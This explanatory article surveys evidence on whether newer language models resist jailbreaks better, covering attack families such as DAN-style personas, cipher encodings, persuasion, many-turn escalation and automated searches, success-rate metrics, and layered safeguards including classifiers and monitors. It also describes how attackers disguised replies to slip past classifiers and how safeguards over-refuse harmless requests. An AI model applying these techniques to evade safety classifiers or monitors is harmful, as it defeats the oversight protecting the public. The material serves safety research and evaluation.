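# Do newer language models resist jailbreaks better than older ones?

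## What jailbreaks are and what "newer" means

A jailbreak is an input that makes a language model give help that its developer trained or configured it to refuse, such as writing working malware or instructions for a chemical weapon. Language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. People began sharing jailbreaks soon after ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and developers have been patching, retraining and adding protections ever since. To check whether developers are making progress, testers can attack an old model and a new one and count the successful jailbreaks. The result depends on the attack, on what exactly each model's name refers to, and on what makes one version "newer" than another.

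### Why a chat model refuses

A model has to learn to refuse. Developers first train it to predict text and then to follow instructions. At that stage, it will answer a question about poisons roughly as readily as one about bread. Some laboratories keep such models for research. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Claude's developer Anthropic, calls them "helpful-only".

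Refusal training is a further round of training that teaches the model itself to decline harmful requests. In its best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare the model's replies and the training pushes the model towards the ones they prefer. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, asked several models plain questions about illegal activities. Dolly, an early open model without this training, answered 77% of the time, while GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, answered about 5% of the time. When the researchers added jailbreak prompts to the same questions, GPT-3.5's rate rose to 52% on average, and to 100% for the best prompt. So the training instils a habit of refusing that is less reliable for requests that look unlike the training examples.

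A company that offers a model to the public usually adds safeguards outside the model itself. Safety classifiers are separate models that screen requests, replies or the main model's internal activity, and can block a reply. In the system that Sharma and colleagues built, one classifier checks the request while another scores the reply word by word as it is generated, and can stop it midway. In a large set of jailbreak attempts about chemical weapons, 86% succeeded against Claude 3.5 Sonnet with refusal training alone, and fewer than 5% succeeded once the classifiers were added. The classifiers required about 24% more computing and caused some over-refusal, the blocking of harmless requests, with refusals on real traffic rising by 0.38 percentage points.

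Attackers then found ways to disguise a reply so that it looked harmless on its own. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor that therefore checks each reply together with the request behind it and also reads the guarded model's internal activity. This successor flagged only 0.05% of real traffic.

Anthropic also uses access controls and offline monitoring alongside training and classifiers. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for GPT-6 Astra, with stricter limits for accounts that OpenAI considers higher risk. Together, these protections make up the safeguard stack, and testing the model alone can give a very different number from testing the whole stack. For instance, the jailbreak scores in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) come from the model without its production classifiers, so they measure one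 layer of the stack.

### The main families of attack

The first jailbreaks came largely from hobbyists. Shen and colleagues collected 1,405 of them from Reddit, Discord, websites and public datasets over the year starting in December 2022, and traced them to 803 accounts, most of which had shared only one. The most famous was "DAN", short for "do anything now". *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering* (2023) follows its versions. As OpenAI began to block the older ones, users wrote replacements, and the latest at the time succeeded in all 200 attempts.

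Researchers soon added methods of their own. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of the field, sort 34 attacks into seven types by mechanism. With a little regrouping, the families that matter most here are these:

- Role-play personas cast the model as a character to whom the rules supposedly do not apply. DAN belongs here.
- Encodings and templates change the request's packaging. An encoding puts it into a cipher or some other unusual form, as CipherChat (2023) does, while a template is a ready-made wrapper that fits many requests.
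- Persuasion makes a harmful request look legitimate through argument or framing. The standard example is PAP (2024), short for persuasive adversarial prompts.
- Many-turn escalation starts with harmless conversation and moves towards the forbidden subject by degrees, as in Crescendo (2024).
- Optimised strings come out of a calculation. GCG (2023), short for greedy coordinate gradient, uses the model's internal numbers to search for a sequence of characters, often gibberish to a human reader, that makes a harmful answer more likely.
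- Automated search hands the work to a second language model, which writes an attack, sees how the target replies and tries again. PAIR and TAP (both 2023) work this way.

Attackers combine these methods freely. Most of the methods require only what an ordinary customer can do, which is send text and read the reply. GCG is the exception because it requires access to the model's internals, but an attacker can compute a string on one model and try it on another. An attack that also works on another model is said to transfer. Handwritten prompts can transfer too. Shen and colleagues collected prompts, nearly all written for ChatGPT, and the best of them succeeded 91% of the time on Google's PaLM 2.

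### Static and adaptive, narrow and universal

A static attack is a fixed prompt or template that the attacker uses regardless of the target's replies. In an adaptive attack, the attacker revises the prompt based on those replies or designs the attack around the target's specific defences.

GPT-3.5 is an early example of how a static test can measure a developer's familiarity with old jailbreak prompts more than a model's resistance to new ones. Shen and colleagues ran the same prompts against three dated versions of the model. The average success rate was 69% for the March 2023 version, 67% for June and 10% for November. But the November version also refused to add one and one when the sum was inside a known jailbreak prompt, so the researchers suspected an undisclosed safeguard that recognised the prompts themselves. After they lightly reworded the prompts, the highest success rate of any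 single prompt, which had dropped to 48%, went back up to 86%. It took about three rewordings on average to exceed 48%.

Jailbreaks also differ in how much they unlock. Some work on one request and fail on the next, while a universal jailbreak is a single technique that works across a wide range of forbidden requests on a given system. Sharma and colleagues concentrate on universal jailbreaks because an untrained person attempting a long chemical procedure needs detailed help at many steps and cannot tell when an answer is wrong. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds a milder grade, the minor jailbreak, which only works on requests that the classifiers block out of caution and that are probably harmless.

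### Counting successes

Most of the numbers in this field come from red-teaming, authorised testing in which people or programs play the attacker. Xu and colleagues set out the usual procedure formally. The attacker turns a harmful request P into a disguised prompt T(P). The model M returns a reply, M(T(P)). A judge, which may be a person or another model, then decides whether the reply fulfils P. The judge compares the reply with the original request and ignores the disguised one, because the disguise may hide what the attacker wanted. The attack success rate, or ASR, is then:

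ASR = (attempts that the judge counts as successful) / (all attempts)

Suppose a tester tries one template five times on each of 40 forbidden requests, for a total of 200 attempts. If the judge counts 30 successes, the ASR is 30/200, or 15%. An attack that gets six requests answered every time has the same ASR as one that gets 30 different requests answered once each, though the first is far more dependable and the second works on far more requests. The choice of judge and the number of tries also affect the ASR a good deal.

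The count also doesn't start from zero, because models answer some prohibited questions without a jailbreak. GPT-3.5 answered 41% of the questions in Shen and colleagues' set this way. The set covered 13 kinds of request that OpenAI's usage policy prohibited at the time, including political lobbying and legal opinions, and the model seldom refused questions on subjects like these.

### Five meanings of "newer"

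The plainest meaning of "newer" is a new generation, a major new model in a family, such as GPT-4 after GPT-3.5. Even between those two models, tests in 2023 gave mixed results. The prompts that Shen and colleagues tested had an average success rate of 69% on both. *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering*, which used other prompts and questions, reports 13% to 38% fewer successes on GPT-4 for six of eight kinds of request and no difference for the other two.

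A point release is a smaller numbered update within a generation, such as Claude Fable 5.1. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 and published the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September.

Developers also change a model's behaviour without changing its name, sometimes without any announcement. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 and complained that outsiders could not tell when or how OpenAI altered them. They applied one popular role-play attack to 100 sensitive questions. GPT-4 answered 78% of them in March and 31% in June; GPT-3.5 went from 100% to 96%. Without the attack, GPT-4's rate fell from 21% to 5%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 2% to 8%. A table from that summer that lists "GPT-4" without a date therefore doesn't show which version was tested. The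 problem persists in the Astra system card, where OpenAI notes that its scores for earlier models may come from later versions than the ones it first released.

"Newer" is also easy to confuse with "larger" or "more capable". Companies sell several models at once, and the latest may not be the most capable. Claude Opus 5 came out on 24 July 2026, about six weeks after Fable 5, but Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 describes it as no more capable overall than Fable 5.

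Finally, a product can change while its underlying model stays the same, as happened with Fable 5. Anthropic released it on 9 June 2026 together with Mythos 5, which is the same model with fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted partners. Three days later the company suspended both, after the US government imposed export controls in response to a jailbreak that Amazon researchers had found. Fable 5 returned on 1 July behind a new classifier. In Anthropic's tests, the classifier blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocked more harmless coding requests. On 7 August, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company adjusted a different set of protections so that about 85% fewer biology questions fell back to a weaker model. Tests of "Fable 5" in early June, July and late August would therefore be tests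 of three different systems with the same underlying model.

### Closed models and downloadable weights

Only the developer of a closed model, one that runs on the company's own servers and that users reach over the internet, can make this last kind of change. Other developers publish the weights, the numbers that make up the model, for anyone to download. These open-weight models are easier to date, because each release is a fixed file, but much harder to protect. The AI Security Institute, the UK government's testing body, explains why in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025. Whoever holds the weights can easily strip out the refusal training and switch off any classifiers, and the developer cannot patch a copy already on someone else's computer. A newer open-weight model may well have better refusal training than its predecessor, but that helps only against people who leave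 the training in place.

### Three answers

People give three answers to this question, and each has evidence behind it. The first is that newer systems are much harder to break. The AI Security Institute tested two leading systems released six months apart, and its experts took 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the older one and more than seven hours in the newer one. The second is that robustness rises and falls from release to release, so a later release date alone is weak evidence of robustness. Among very recent systems, the Institute found some that gave way to basic, widely available jailbreaks and others that took specialists many hours to break. The third is that the same weakness persists despite the improvements. By December 2025, the Institute had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested.

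## The view that newer systems are much harder to jailbreak

The best evidence for this view comes from two biological-misuse tests by the AI Security Institute. Its experts took 10 minutes to jailbreak a system released in 2024 and seven hours, roughly 40 times the effort, to jailbreak one released in 2025. The institute doesn't name either system. The experts broke the older one quickly because someone had already published an attack that worked, but they had to develop a new attack for the newer one.

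### What the 40-fold figure measures

The Institute stopped timing once an attack got the system to comply with a high proportion of harmful requests that its developer had trained it to refuse. The two finished attacks performed about equally well, so their success rates alone would have made the two systems look equally weak. The search time shows how much work each attack took, which is what matters for the optimistic view. That view can be right even if newer systems can be broken, as long as breaking one now takes skill and patience that most would-be attackers lack. The Institute expects that a novice would need far longer than its experts did to develop a similar attack.

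Delaying a jailbreak has some value even if it eventually succeeds. The cost of building a model with a given ability falls quickly, so a dangerous ability that only a few well-guarded systems have today will probably appear later in cheap, unguarded ones. The Institute argues that strong safeguards on the leading systems can give governments and others time to prepare, sometimes called an "adaptation buffer", before that happens.

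The Institute also cautions that biological misuse is one of the most heavily defended subjects, and that progress on other subjects and at other companies has been much patchier. It adds that a system that complies hasn't necessarily given dangerous help, since the measure doesn't cover whether the information is accurate or whether a novice could use it.

The ratio also compares two different tasks. The ten minutes covers finding and applying a published attack, but not the hours someone else spent working it out, while the seven hours covers inventing a new one. If nobody had published the first attack, the older system would have looked harder to break and the ratio would have been smaller. Still, real attackers can read published jailbreaks too, so a system that withstands them has blocked the easiest way in. The testers also had six more months of practice when they tested the newer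 system, which if anything would make the ratio too small. Because the comparison covers only one pair of systems and one subject, "about 40 times" is best taken as a sign that the change was large.

Xander Davies's team at the Institute has attacked systems from most of the leading laboratories, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's classifiers, and works with the companies to fix the weaknesses it finds. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about this testing, Davies calls the change from 10 minutes to seven hours "real progress" and says it would have been very welcome news six months earlier.

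The talk also helps explain why outsiders hear conflicting accounts of how robust new models are. Companies concentrate their defences on a narrow set of requests. A new model can therefore look very robust in its developer's published tests, yet within days people on social media are posting toxic replies they easily got from it. These accounts can both be accurate because they concern different requests.

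Davies calls time to break "a pretty rough metric", though, and the team is working on better ones. The team has still jailbroken every model it has tried. Davies credits the gains mainly to targeted investment by the companies, with smarter models playing a small part at most. Attackers have responded to each improvement in defenses with more sophisticated methods. Davies expects attacks to keep getting more complex and thinks the field is "a long way from cracking it" against determined adversaries. These points are consistent with the claim that breaking the best-defended systems now takes more effort, but they count against extrapolating from the 10-minute and seven-hour results to a future system that nobody can break.

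### What developers added

The AI Security Institute links the progress to extra layers of protection that several companies added. Its examples include better safety training, such as OpenAI's deliberative alignment, and real-time monitoring, such as Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers. It also mentions greater efforts to find universal jailbreaks and fix them quickly.

Deliberative alignment, which OpenAI introduced in December 2024 for models that reason in writing before they answer, teaches a model its safety rules directly, whereas ordinary refusal training leaves the model to infer them from examples of good and bad replies. To make the training examples, OpenAI gives a model a request and the relevant parts of its safety policy, and the model writes out how the policy applies before it answers. A judge model that can also see the policy picks out the good examples. OpenAI then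 deletes the policy from the prompts and trains on what is left, so that the model learns to recall the policy without being shown it. Finally, during reinforcement learning, a judge model with access to the policy scores the model's answers to further requests.

A jailbreak may disguise a request so that it resembles nothing in the training data. A model that first works out what the user is asking for can still identify the rule that covers it. For instance, if a request arrives in a cipher, the model can decode it in its reasoning, identify the subject and refuse.

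Constitutional Classifiers are separate from the main model and enforce a written policy. Anthropic starts with a "constitution", a plain-language list of allowed and forbidden kinds of content. It permits instructions for making mustard, for example, but not mustard gas. A language model then writes large numbers of sample requests and replies for each category. Anthropic adds translations and versions in the style of known jailbreaks, and trains the classifiers on all of these examples. When a new concern arises, the company can edit the list and generate new examples without retraining the main model.

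Anthropic tested a prototype filter by offering up to $15,000 to anyone who could break it. Participants had to get detailed answers to ten forbidden questions with a single jailbreak. Over two months, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying, and nobody succeeded. But the prototype blocked too many harmless requests and used a lot of computing. The modest increases in refusals and computing that Sharma and colleagues reported are for a later, less strict version. The sharp drop in successful attacks comes from testing that later version with machine-written jailbreaks, not from the 3,000 hours of human attacks on the prototype.

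Cunningham and colleagues built a successor that needs even less computing. A light check based on the main model's internal activity screens all traffic, and only suspicious exchanges go on to a classifier that needs more computing. The system uses about 40 times less computing than the team's first version of a classifier that reads request and reply together. After more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming, the team reported strong protection against universal jailbreaks.

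Rapid repair is the least technical of the additions. When a tester reports a jailbreak, the developer reproduces it, changes the safeguards and runs the attack again to check that it fails. The developer can then save the attack and replay it against every later model. OpenAI now has a team responding to new reports around the clock, and it tests each release against jailbreaks found in earlier rounds. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI found that previously reported cyber jailbreaks no longer produced any qualifying results on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. These repairs soon make published attacks useless, but it is much harder to know how they affect attacks that nobody has reported yet.

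### A current safeguard stack

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes how a recent product combines these layers of defense. GPT-5.6 came out in July 2026 as a family of three models: Sol, the most capable; Terra, which is cheaper; and Luna, the fastest. All three have refusal training, and OpenAI trains the classifiers separately so that the layers are less likely to miss the same attacks.

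While Sol or Terra is writing a reply on a sensitive subject, activation classifiers monitor the numbers inside the model for patterns that tend to come before harmful content. If such a pattern appears, the system stops sending text to the user while a separate check examines the content, and the reply then either resumes or ends. These patterns differ between models, so OpenAI has to retrain the classifiers for each one.

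A two-tier monitor covers every conversation with all three models. First, a fast classifier checks only whether the conversation is about biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. If it is, the conversation goes to a slower reasoning model that matches the reply to a written list of threats and blocks it if it falls into a high-risk category. Other automated systems look for patterns across a user's conversations, and OpenAI can restrict or ban the account. Vetted researchers can apply for looser limits.

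On a deliberately difficult set of test cases, the whole monitoring system caught 94.8% of the high-risk biology material and 80.6% of the cybersecurity material. OpenAI defends these rates by arguing that serious misuse takes many steps, with dozens to hundreds of exchanges for a cyberattack, and that an attacker who needs a new jailbreak for each step will soon struggle. Suppose a task has 50 steps and a separate disguise gets each one past the safeguards 90% of the time. If the steps are independent, the chance of finishing without a block is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. An attacker can try again after a block, but repeated blocks draw attention to the account.

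This reasoning fails for a universal jailbreak, because a disguise that works at the first step is likely to work at the other 49. OpenAI therefore spent more than 700,000 GPU-hours on automated searches for universal jailbreaks before the release, equivalent to running one Nvidia A100 chip for about 80 years. It then tried the best jailbreak it found on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. With blocking switched off, Sol solved 83.0% of the tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the disguise hardly impaired the model. With the safeguards on, Sol solved 10.0% with the jailbreak, and none after OpenAI strengthened them.

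That zero applies to one attack, which OpenAI had already found and studied. Four private red-teaming organisations also tested the system for more than a month, and OpenAI fixed everything they reported before it launched the system. But the AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round of its testing, and expected to find more like them after the fixes.

The underlying model contributed little to any improvement. Without the production safeguards, Sol did about as well as GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's many-turn jailbreak test, and its rate of safe replies to severe biology requests fell from 95.8% to 94.3%. OpenAI also reports that Sol's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models. This is limited evidence of better resistance, since a more cautious filter will block more harmless activity too. OpenAI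 acknowledges that the safeguards can hinder legitimate users and lets them retry a blocked request on a less capable model.

### Later changes to the stack

With GPT-6 Astra, two months later, OpenAI turned its attention to the model itself. It trained Astra against attacks from automated red-teamers, among them a model called GPT-Red, whose job is to find new ways of breaking other models. OpenAI then measured how often Astra and its predecessors refused a fixed set of jailbreak prompts, with the production safeguards off:

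| Subject of the prompts | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 11.5% | 5.8% | 97.3% |
| Biology, severe | 12.1% | 10.3% | 98.2% |
| Violence, moderate | 22.3% | 21.6% | 94.7% |
| Violence, severe | 38.0% | 48.3% | 98.3% |
| Cybersecurity | 57.0% | 59.0% | 91.5% |

At face value, the first row shows a larger improvement than the increase from 10 minutes to seven hours. But the attacking models wrote these prompts specifically to break earlier GPT models, so the low scores in the first two columns partly reflect how OpenAI built the test. The prompts also don't adapt to Astra's replies. As a useful precaution against favoring its new model, OpenAI took half of the prompts from an attacker that had played no part in Astra's training.

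Astra also resisted attackers that adjust their approach over a conversation better than its predecessors did, even though these attackers were quite different from the ones in its training. This is better evidence of a general improvement than the table, because Astra couldn't have achieved it just by learning to recognise particular prompts.

Some outside testing of the full system also supports this view. The four private organisations found no jailbreak of Astra that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. SecureBio, a group that assesses the biological risks of AI, tested a mix of harmless requests and requests that a safe system should refuse. Astra with its safeguards refused 82.9% of the latter, compared with 66.2% for Sol. But it also allowed fewer of the harmless requests, 95.3% compared with 99%, so part of the gain in safety came from stricter refusals that also affected legitimate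 users. Astra's 82.9% is well below the 97% and 98% in the table, although the two tests use different requests and standards.

The next release, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November 2026 and shows why developers don't rely on the model alone. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a blog review of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), Mowshowitz (2026) reports that OpenAI saw jailbreak resistance get worse during development and responded by adjusting the models' refusal boundaries for high-risk requests. Mowshowitz considers the problem only partly mitigated.

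SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a related failure. One of its tests asks for help evading the screening meant to keep people from obtaining dangerous biological material. With the outer biology classifiers switched off, an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra rarely refused, unlike earlier models in the same condition. SecureBio shared its preliminary findings on 30 October and received updated versions on 6 November, and the updated model refused every request in the test. The versions with full production safeguards had refused throughout, so an ordinary user would not have got this help even when the model alone rarely refused.

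## The view that robustness rises and falls from release to release

OpenAI saw jailbreak resistance drop while developing GPT-6.2 Astra, the successor to GPT-6 Astra. People who hold this view consider such drops normal, because retraining a model changes many things at once and a developer can lose resistance while improving something else. They can accept that some systems are now much harder to break, but they deny that anyone can infer a model's robustness from its release date.

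The most detailed evidence comes from *Robustness Over Time* (Liu, Cong and colleagues, 2026), which tested successive versions of three model families: OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o; Meta's Llama 1 to 3; and Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 to 3. Anyone can download the Llama and Qwen models, but the GPT models are closed.

### Ten versions of GPT

The team put forbidden questions to each version, first plainly and then with three automated attacks: the searches PAIR and TAP, and GPTFuzz, which starts from jailbreak templates that people wrote, changes them at random and checks which variants work. GPT-4 acted as judge, and it counted even partial or indirect help as a success for the attacker. The scores for each version are in a preprint of the paper, *Robustness Over Time* (2023), which the team has since extended to newer models. They show the percentage of requests that each version refused,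 so higher is safer:

| Version | Plain requests | GPTFuzz | PAIR | TAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, June 2023 | 71.3 | 14.4 | 25.0 | 28.7 |
| GPT-3.5, November 2023 | 100.0 | 56.2 | 36.3 | 38.7 |
| GPT-3.5, January 2024 | 97.5 | 25.0 | 23.1 | 28.7 |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | 53.7 | 20.6 | 50.0 | 62.5 |
| GPT-4, November 2023 | 91.2 | 33.8 | 55.0 | 69.4 |
| GPT-4, January 2024 | 85.0 | 53.7 | 68.1 | 78.7 |
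| GPT-4, April 2024 | 69.4 | 13.7 | 63.4 | 71.9 |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | 53.7 | 21.9 | 10.6 | 21.3 |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | 68.1 | 45.6 | 21.9 | 27.5 |
| GPT-4o, November 2024 | 71.9 | 55.0 | 22.5 | 35.0 |

GPT-3.5 became much more resistant in November 2023 but lost most or all of the gain under each attack by January. GPT-4's resistance grew over three versions, but between January and April 2024 its refusal rate under GPTFuzz fell from 53.7% to 13.7%, below the first version's rate. Only GPT-4o improved with every update, though its last gain under PAIR is too small to mean much.

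Under PAIR and TAP, robustness fell most between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The last GPT-4 in the table refused 63.4% of PAIR's requests, and the first GPT-4o, a month later, refused 10.6%. Liu and colleagues describe GPT-4 and GPT-4o as incrementally more robust overall, which is fair for GPT-4o's own updates. But customers who switched in May 2024 got a model that was far easier to break with two of the three attacks.

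### What the most resistant GPT-3.5 lost

Liu and colleagues also ran two kinds of test that don't involve forbidden requests. In the misclassification tests, a model labels short texts, for example as positive or negative, after the researchers alter the wording with changes such as misspellings and synonyms. In the hallucination tests, it has to choose between a correct answer and a made-up one.

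The November 2023 version of GPT-3.5 was the most resistant of the three to jailbreaks but the worst at labelling. It got 18.9% of the sentiment labels right even when the wording was unaltered, while the other two versions got 87.4% and 74.2%. It also did worst on two of the three hallucination tasks. It answered 55.4% of questions correctly, against 77.4% for the June version and 68.5% for the January version.

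The researchers suspect new safety systems that OpenAI announced at about that time. This fits Shen and colleagues' observation that the November version refused to add one and one inside a known jailbreak prompt. But the labelling was also poor partly because the November version often ignored the required answer format. Its score of 18.9% on a choice between two labels is well below what guessing would give.

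The team couldn't inspect OpenAI's training, so it tested the trade-off on a small Qwen2 model. After further training on about 20,000 safety examples, the model refused more requests, with or without a jailbreak, but got worse at three of the labelling tasks. This trade-off could explain the rise and fall of GPT-3.5, if OpenAI tightened the model, found that it had become less useful and loosened it again. Whether OpenAI did so in January 2024 is a guess.

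### A score that can improve while the model gets worse

Researchers often want one number for how much an attack weakens a model. Liu and colleagues use the performance drop rate, or PDR:

PDR = (CTS − RTS) / CTS

For jailbreaks, the "clean test score" (CTS) is the share of plain forbidden requests that the model refuses, and the "robust test score" (RTS) is the share it refuses under attack. A lower PDR is supposed to mean a more robust model.

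In January 2024, GPT-4 refused 85.0% of plain requests and 68.1% of those attacked with PAIR, so its PDR was (0.850 − 0.681) / 0.850, or about 0.20. In April it refused 69.4% and 63.4%, which gives (0.694 − 0.634) / 0.694, or about 0.09. The April model refused fewer requests of both kinds, but its PDR appeared to improve, falling by more than half, because its refusal rate dropped more on plain requests than on attacked ones.

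Conversely, the PDR can worsen even when the newer model is at least as safe. Between versions 2.5 and 3, the smallest Qwen model's refusals of plain requests rose from 40.0% to 90.6%, and its refusals under TAP rose slightly, from 16.2% to 18.8%, yet its PDR worsened from 0.59 to 0.79. The researchers recognise this problem and advise against relying on the PDR alone. Readers need both refusal rates to interpret a claim that a new model "loses less under attack".

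### Plain refusals and resistance to attack

The Qwen results also show that a developer can make great progress in getting models to refuse openly harmful requests and almost none with disguised ones, so refusal rates on plain requests are a poor guide to jailbreak resistance. In the tables of *Robustness Over Time*, the largest Qwen model refused 21.9% of plain requests in version 1.5, 68.8% in version 2 and 91.9% in version 2.5. Over the same three versions, its refusals under the PAIR attack fell from 34.8% to 15.6% and then 14.9%. From version 1.5 to 2.5, they fell from 35.6% to 20.6% under TAP but rose from 8.8% to 23.8% under GPTFuzz.

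The Llama results are harder to interpret. Liu and colleagues conclude that the Llama 3 models are much less robust, but their comparison mixes base models, which only continue text, with versions that Meta has trained to follow instructions and refuse. The original Llama was a base model, yet it scored at least 96.9% for refusing plain requests. The judge probably counted rambling replies that never answered the request as refusals.

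A fairer comparison, between the chat version of Llama 2 and the instruction-trained version of Llama 3, gives mixed results. At the smallest size, the refusal rate rose from 43.1% to 58.8% under PAIR and from 55.6% to 68.1% under TAP, but fell from 76.2% to 68.1% under GPTFuzz. At the largest size, the newer model did better under PAIR and slightly better under GPTFuzz, but worse under TAP.

### Older and newer, small and large

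Wei, Shang and Bai (2026), in *Evolving Security in LLMs*, came to a similar conclusion with ten models and a partly different set of attacks. They used GPTFuzz again, along with the encoding attack CipherChat and two others. ReNeLLM buries the request inside a harmless-looking task, such as finishing a story. Jailbroken, as they ran it, supplies examples of the forbidden behaviour for the model to follow. They ran 500 attempts per attack on each model, with GPT-4o mini as judge. These are the attack success rates, in per cent, for the older and then the newer model of each pair, so here lower is safer:

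| Attack | Llama 2 7B → Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 2 70B → Llama 3.1 70B | Mistral 7B v0.1 → v0.3 | GPT-3.5 Turbo → GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CipherChat | 77 → 57 | 1 → 56 | 51 → 71 | 83 → 71 |
| GPTFuzz | 16 → 89 | 35 → 41 | 88 → 97 | 39 → 44 |
| Jailbroken | 12 → 28 | 15 → 30 | 47 → 42 | 30 → 15 |
| ReNeLLM | 52 → 77 | 61 → 75 | 81 → 87 | 95 → 52 |

The number before "B" is the model's size in billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. Llama 3.1 did worse than Llama 2 in seven of the eight comparisons, and much worse in some of them. The exception was CipherChat, which worked more often on the small Llama 2 than on its successor, although Wei and colleagues write that Llama 2 was safer against every attack. GPT-4 Turbo, by contrast, did better than GPT-3.5 Turbo against three of the four attacks.

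Larger models weren't reliably safer either. The small Llama 2 resisted three attacks better than the large one, but CipherChat succeeded 77% of the time on the small model and about 1% on the large one. With Llama 3.1, size made a clear difference only against GPTFuzz, which the larger model resisted better. Liu and colleagues also found no dependable benefit from size.

Wei and colleagues point out that attacks may have a low success rate on a weak model because it can't follow a complicated malicious instruction. If so, some of Llama's apparent decline in robustness may be a gain in ability that its refusal training failed to match. The concern about misuse is much the same either way, because the newer model gives the attacker more help.

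Newer models have replaced most of those in both studies. The newest Llama that Wei and colleagues tested dates from 2024, as do the last GPT versions in the study by Liu and colleagues.

### Newer models that also read images

A more recent comparison, *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (Ford, Van Doren and Dix, 2026), led to reports in early 2026 that multimodal models (those that accept images as well as text) were becoming less safe. For the study, 26 professional red-teamers wrote 726 prompts about illegal activity, disinformation and unethical behaviour, half of them text only and half with an image. The researchers, who work at the data company Appen, gave the same prompts to four models and later to their successors. People who didn't know which model had written a reply rated its harmfulness from 1 to 5.

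GPT-4o produced harmful content for 6.7% of the prompts with images and 4.3% of those without. For GPT-5, the rates were 27.4% and 26.2%. Claude Sonnet 3.5 stayed below 3% on both kinds, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 19% to 20%. Mistral's Pixtral models were the easiest to jailbreak in both rounds but improved somewhat, and Alibaba's Qwen models barely changed.

The size of these changes is uncertain because the paper's figures conflict. Its summary reports overall increases of 8% for GPT and 10% for Claude, and a 4% fall in GPT's text-only rate. The rates above imply increases of about 21 points for GPT and at least 16 for Claude, with GPT's text-only rate rising sharply. Both sets of figures show the newer GPT and Claude models doing worse overall, but they support little beyond that.

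The standard for a successful attack was also low, since any harmful content counted. The newer GPT and Claude models refused outright much less often than their predecessors, so the raters had more text in which to find something harmful. Ford and colleagues warn that Claude's low scores come largely from frequent refusals and are a poor measure of how safe its answers are when it does answer. The study is therefore reasonable evidence that two leading companies' newer models gave more objectionable replies to the same prompts. It is much weaker evidence that the kind of serious help the AI Security Institute's testers look for became easier to get. The number of raters also fell from 17 in the first round to 12 in the second, and some of the difference may come from this change in raters.

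### Gains and losses in the same release

Developers' own reports also show resistance moving in both directions at once. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5, dated 30 June 2026, compares it with Claude Sonnet 4.6, its predecessor in the same product line. The tests in this table leave out the classifiers that protect the released product:

| Test | Sonnet 4.6 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless replies to harmful requests, model alone | 97.71% | 96.65% |
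| The same, with the Claude.ai system prompt | 98.29% | 99.20% |
| Malicious coding requests refused | 76.60% | 92.37% |
| Legitimate security requests completed | 97.33% | 91.55% |
| Harmful computer-use tasks refused | 84.82% | 84.68% |

Whether Sonnet 5 did better than Sonnet 4.6 depended on its system prompt, the standing instructions that a company places ahead of every conversation. Without one, as when a person reaches the model through a bare programming interface, Sonnet 5 did slightly worse, mainly because its advice on reducing the harm of illegal drugs sometimes included specific doses. With the system prompt that Anthropic uses on its Claude.ai website, it did better.

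Anthropic also had one AI model probe Sonnet 5 in about 2,900 simulated sessions while another scored the results. Sonnet 5 resisted misuse better than Sonnet 4.6 overall, but it was more likely to obey a harmful system prompt and more susceptible to prefilling, in which the tester inserts harmful replies into the conversation as if the model had written them. Both problems remained rare. In a stronger form of prefilling, the attacker writes the beginning of a reply and the model completes it. Anthropic generally doesn't offer outside users that option on Claude Opus 4.6 or any newer model, including Fable 5, which prevents the attack whether or not the models themselves would resist it.

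In the same card, Mythos 5, which shares its underlying model with Fable 5, refused less often than the earlier Mythos Preview. It refused 90.25% of the malicious coding requests, down from 96.21%, and 85.71% of the harmful computer-use tasks, down from 93.75%. But it also completed 99.64% of the legitimate security requests, up from 89.16%. Many customers would welcome that trade-off, though someone who looked only at the refusal rates would call it a regression.

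OpenAI's results have also been uneven. GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly worse on severe biology requests, GPT-6 Astra did much better on fixed jailbreak prompts, and then came the drop during work on GPT-6.2 Astra.

### How far this applies to well-defended systems

Someone who holds the first view can object that much of this evidence is irrelevant. Most of the models are old, and the automated attacks date from 2023. Many comparisons are between versions only a few months apart, and robustness can dip between versions while still rising over the long run. Most importantly, the studies mostly test a model's own training, whereas the 40-fold increase in the AI Security Institute's testing time was measured on complete systems and on one heavily guarded subject.

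The GPT figures give little support to the argument from a long-term trend. In the 17 months between the GPT-4 of June 2023 and the GPT-4o of November 2024, refusals rose from 20.6% to 55.0% under the GPTFuzz attack, but fell from 50.0% to 22.5% under PAIR and from 62.5% to 35.0% under TAP.

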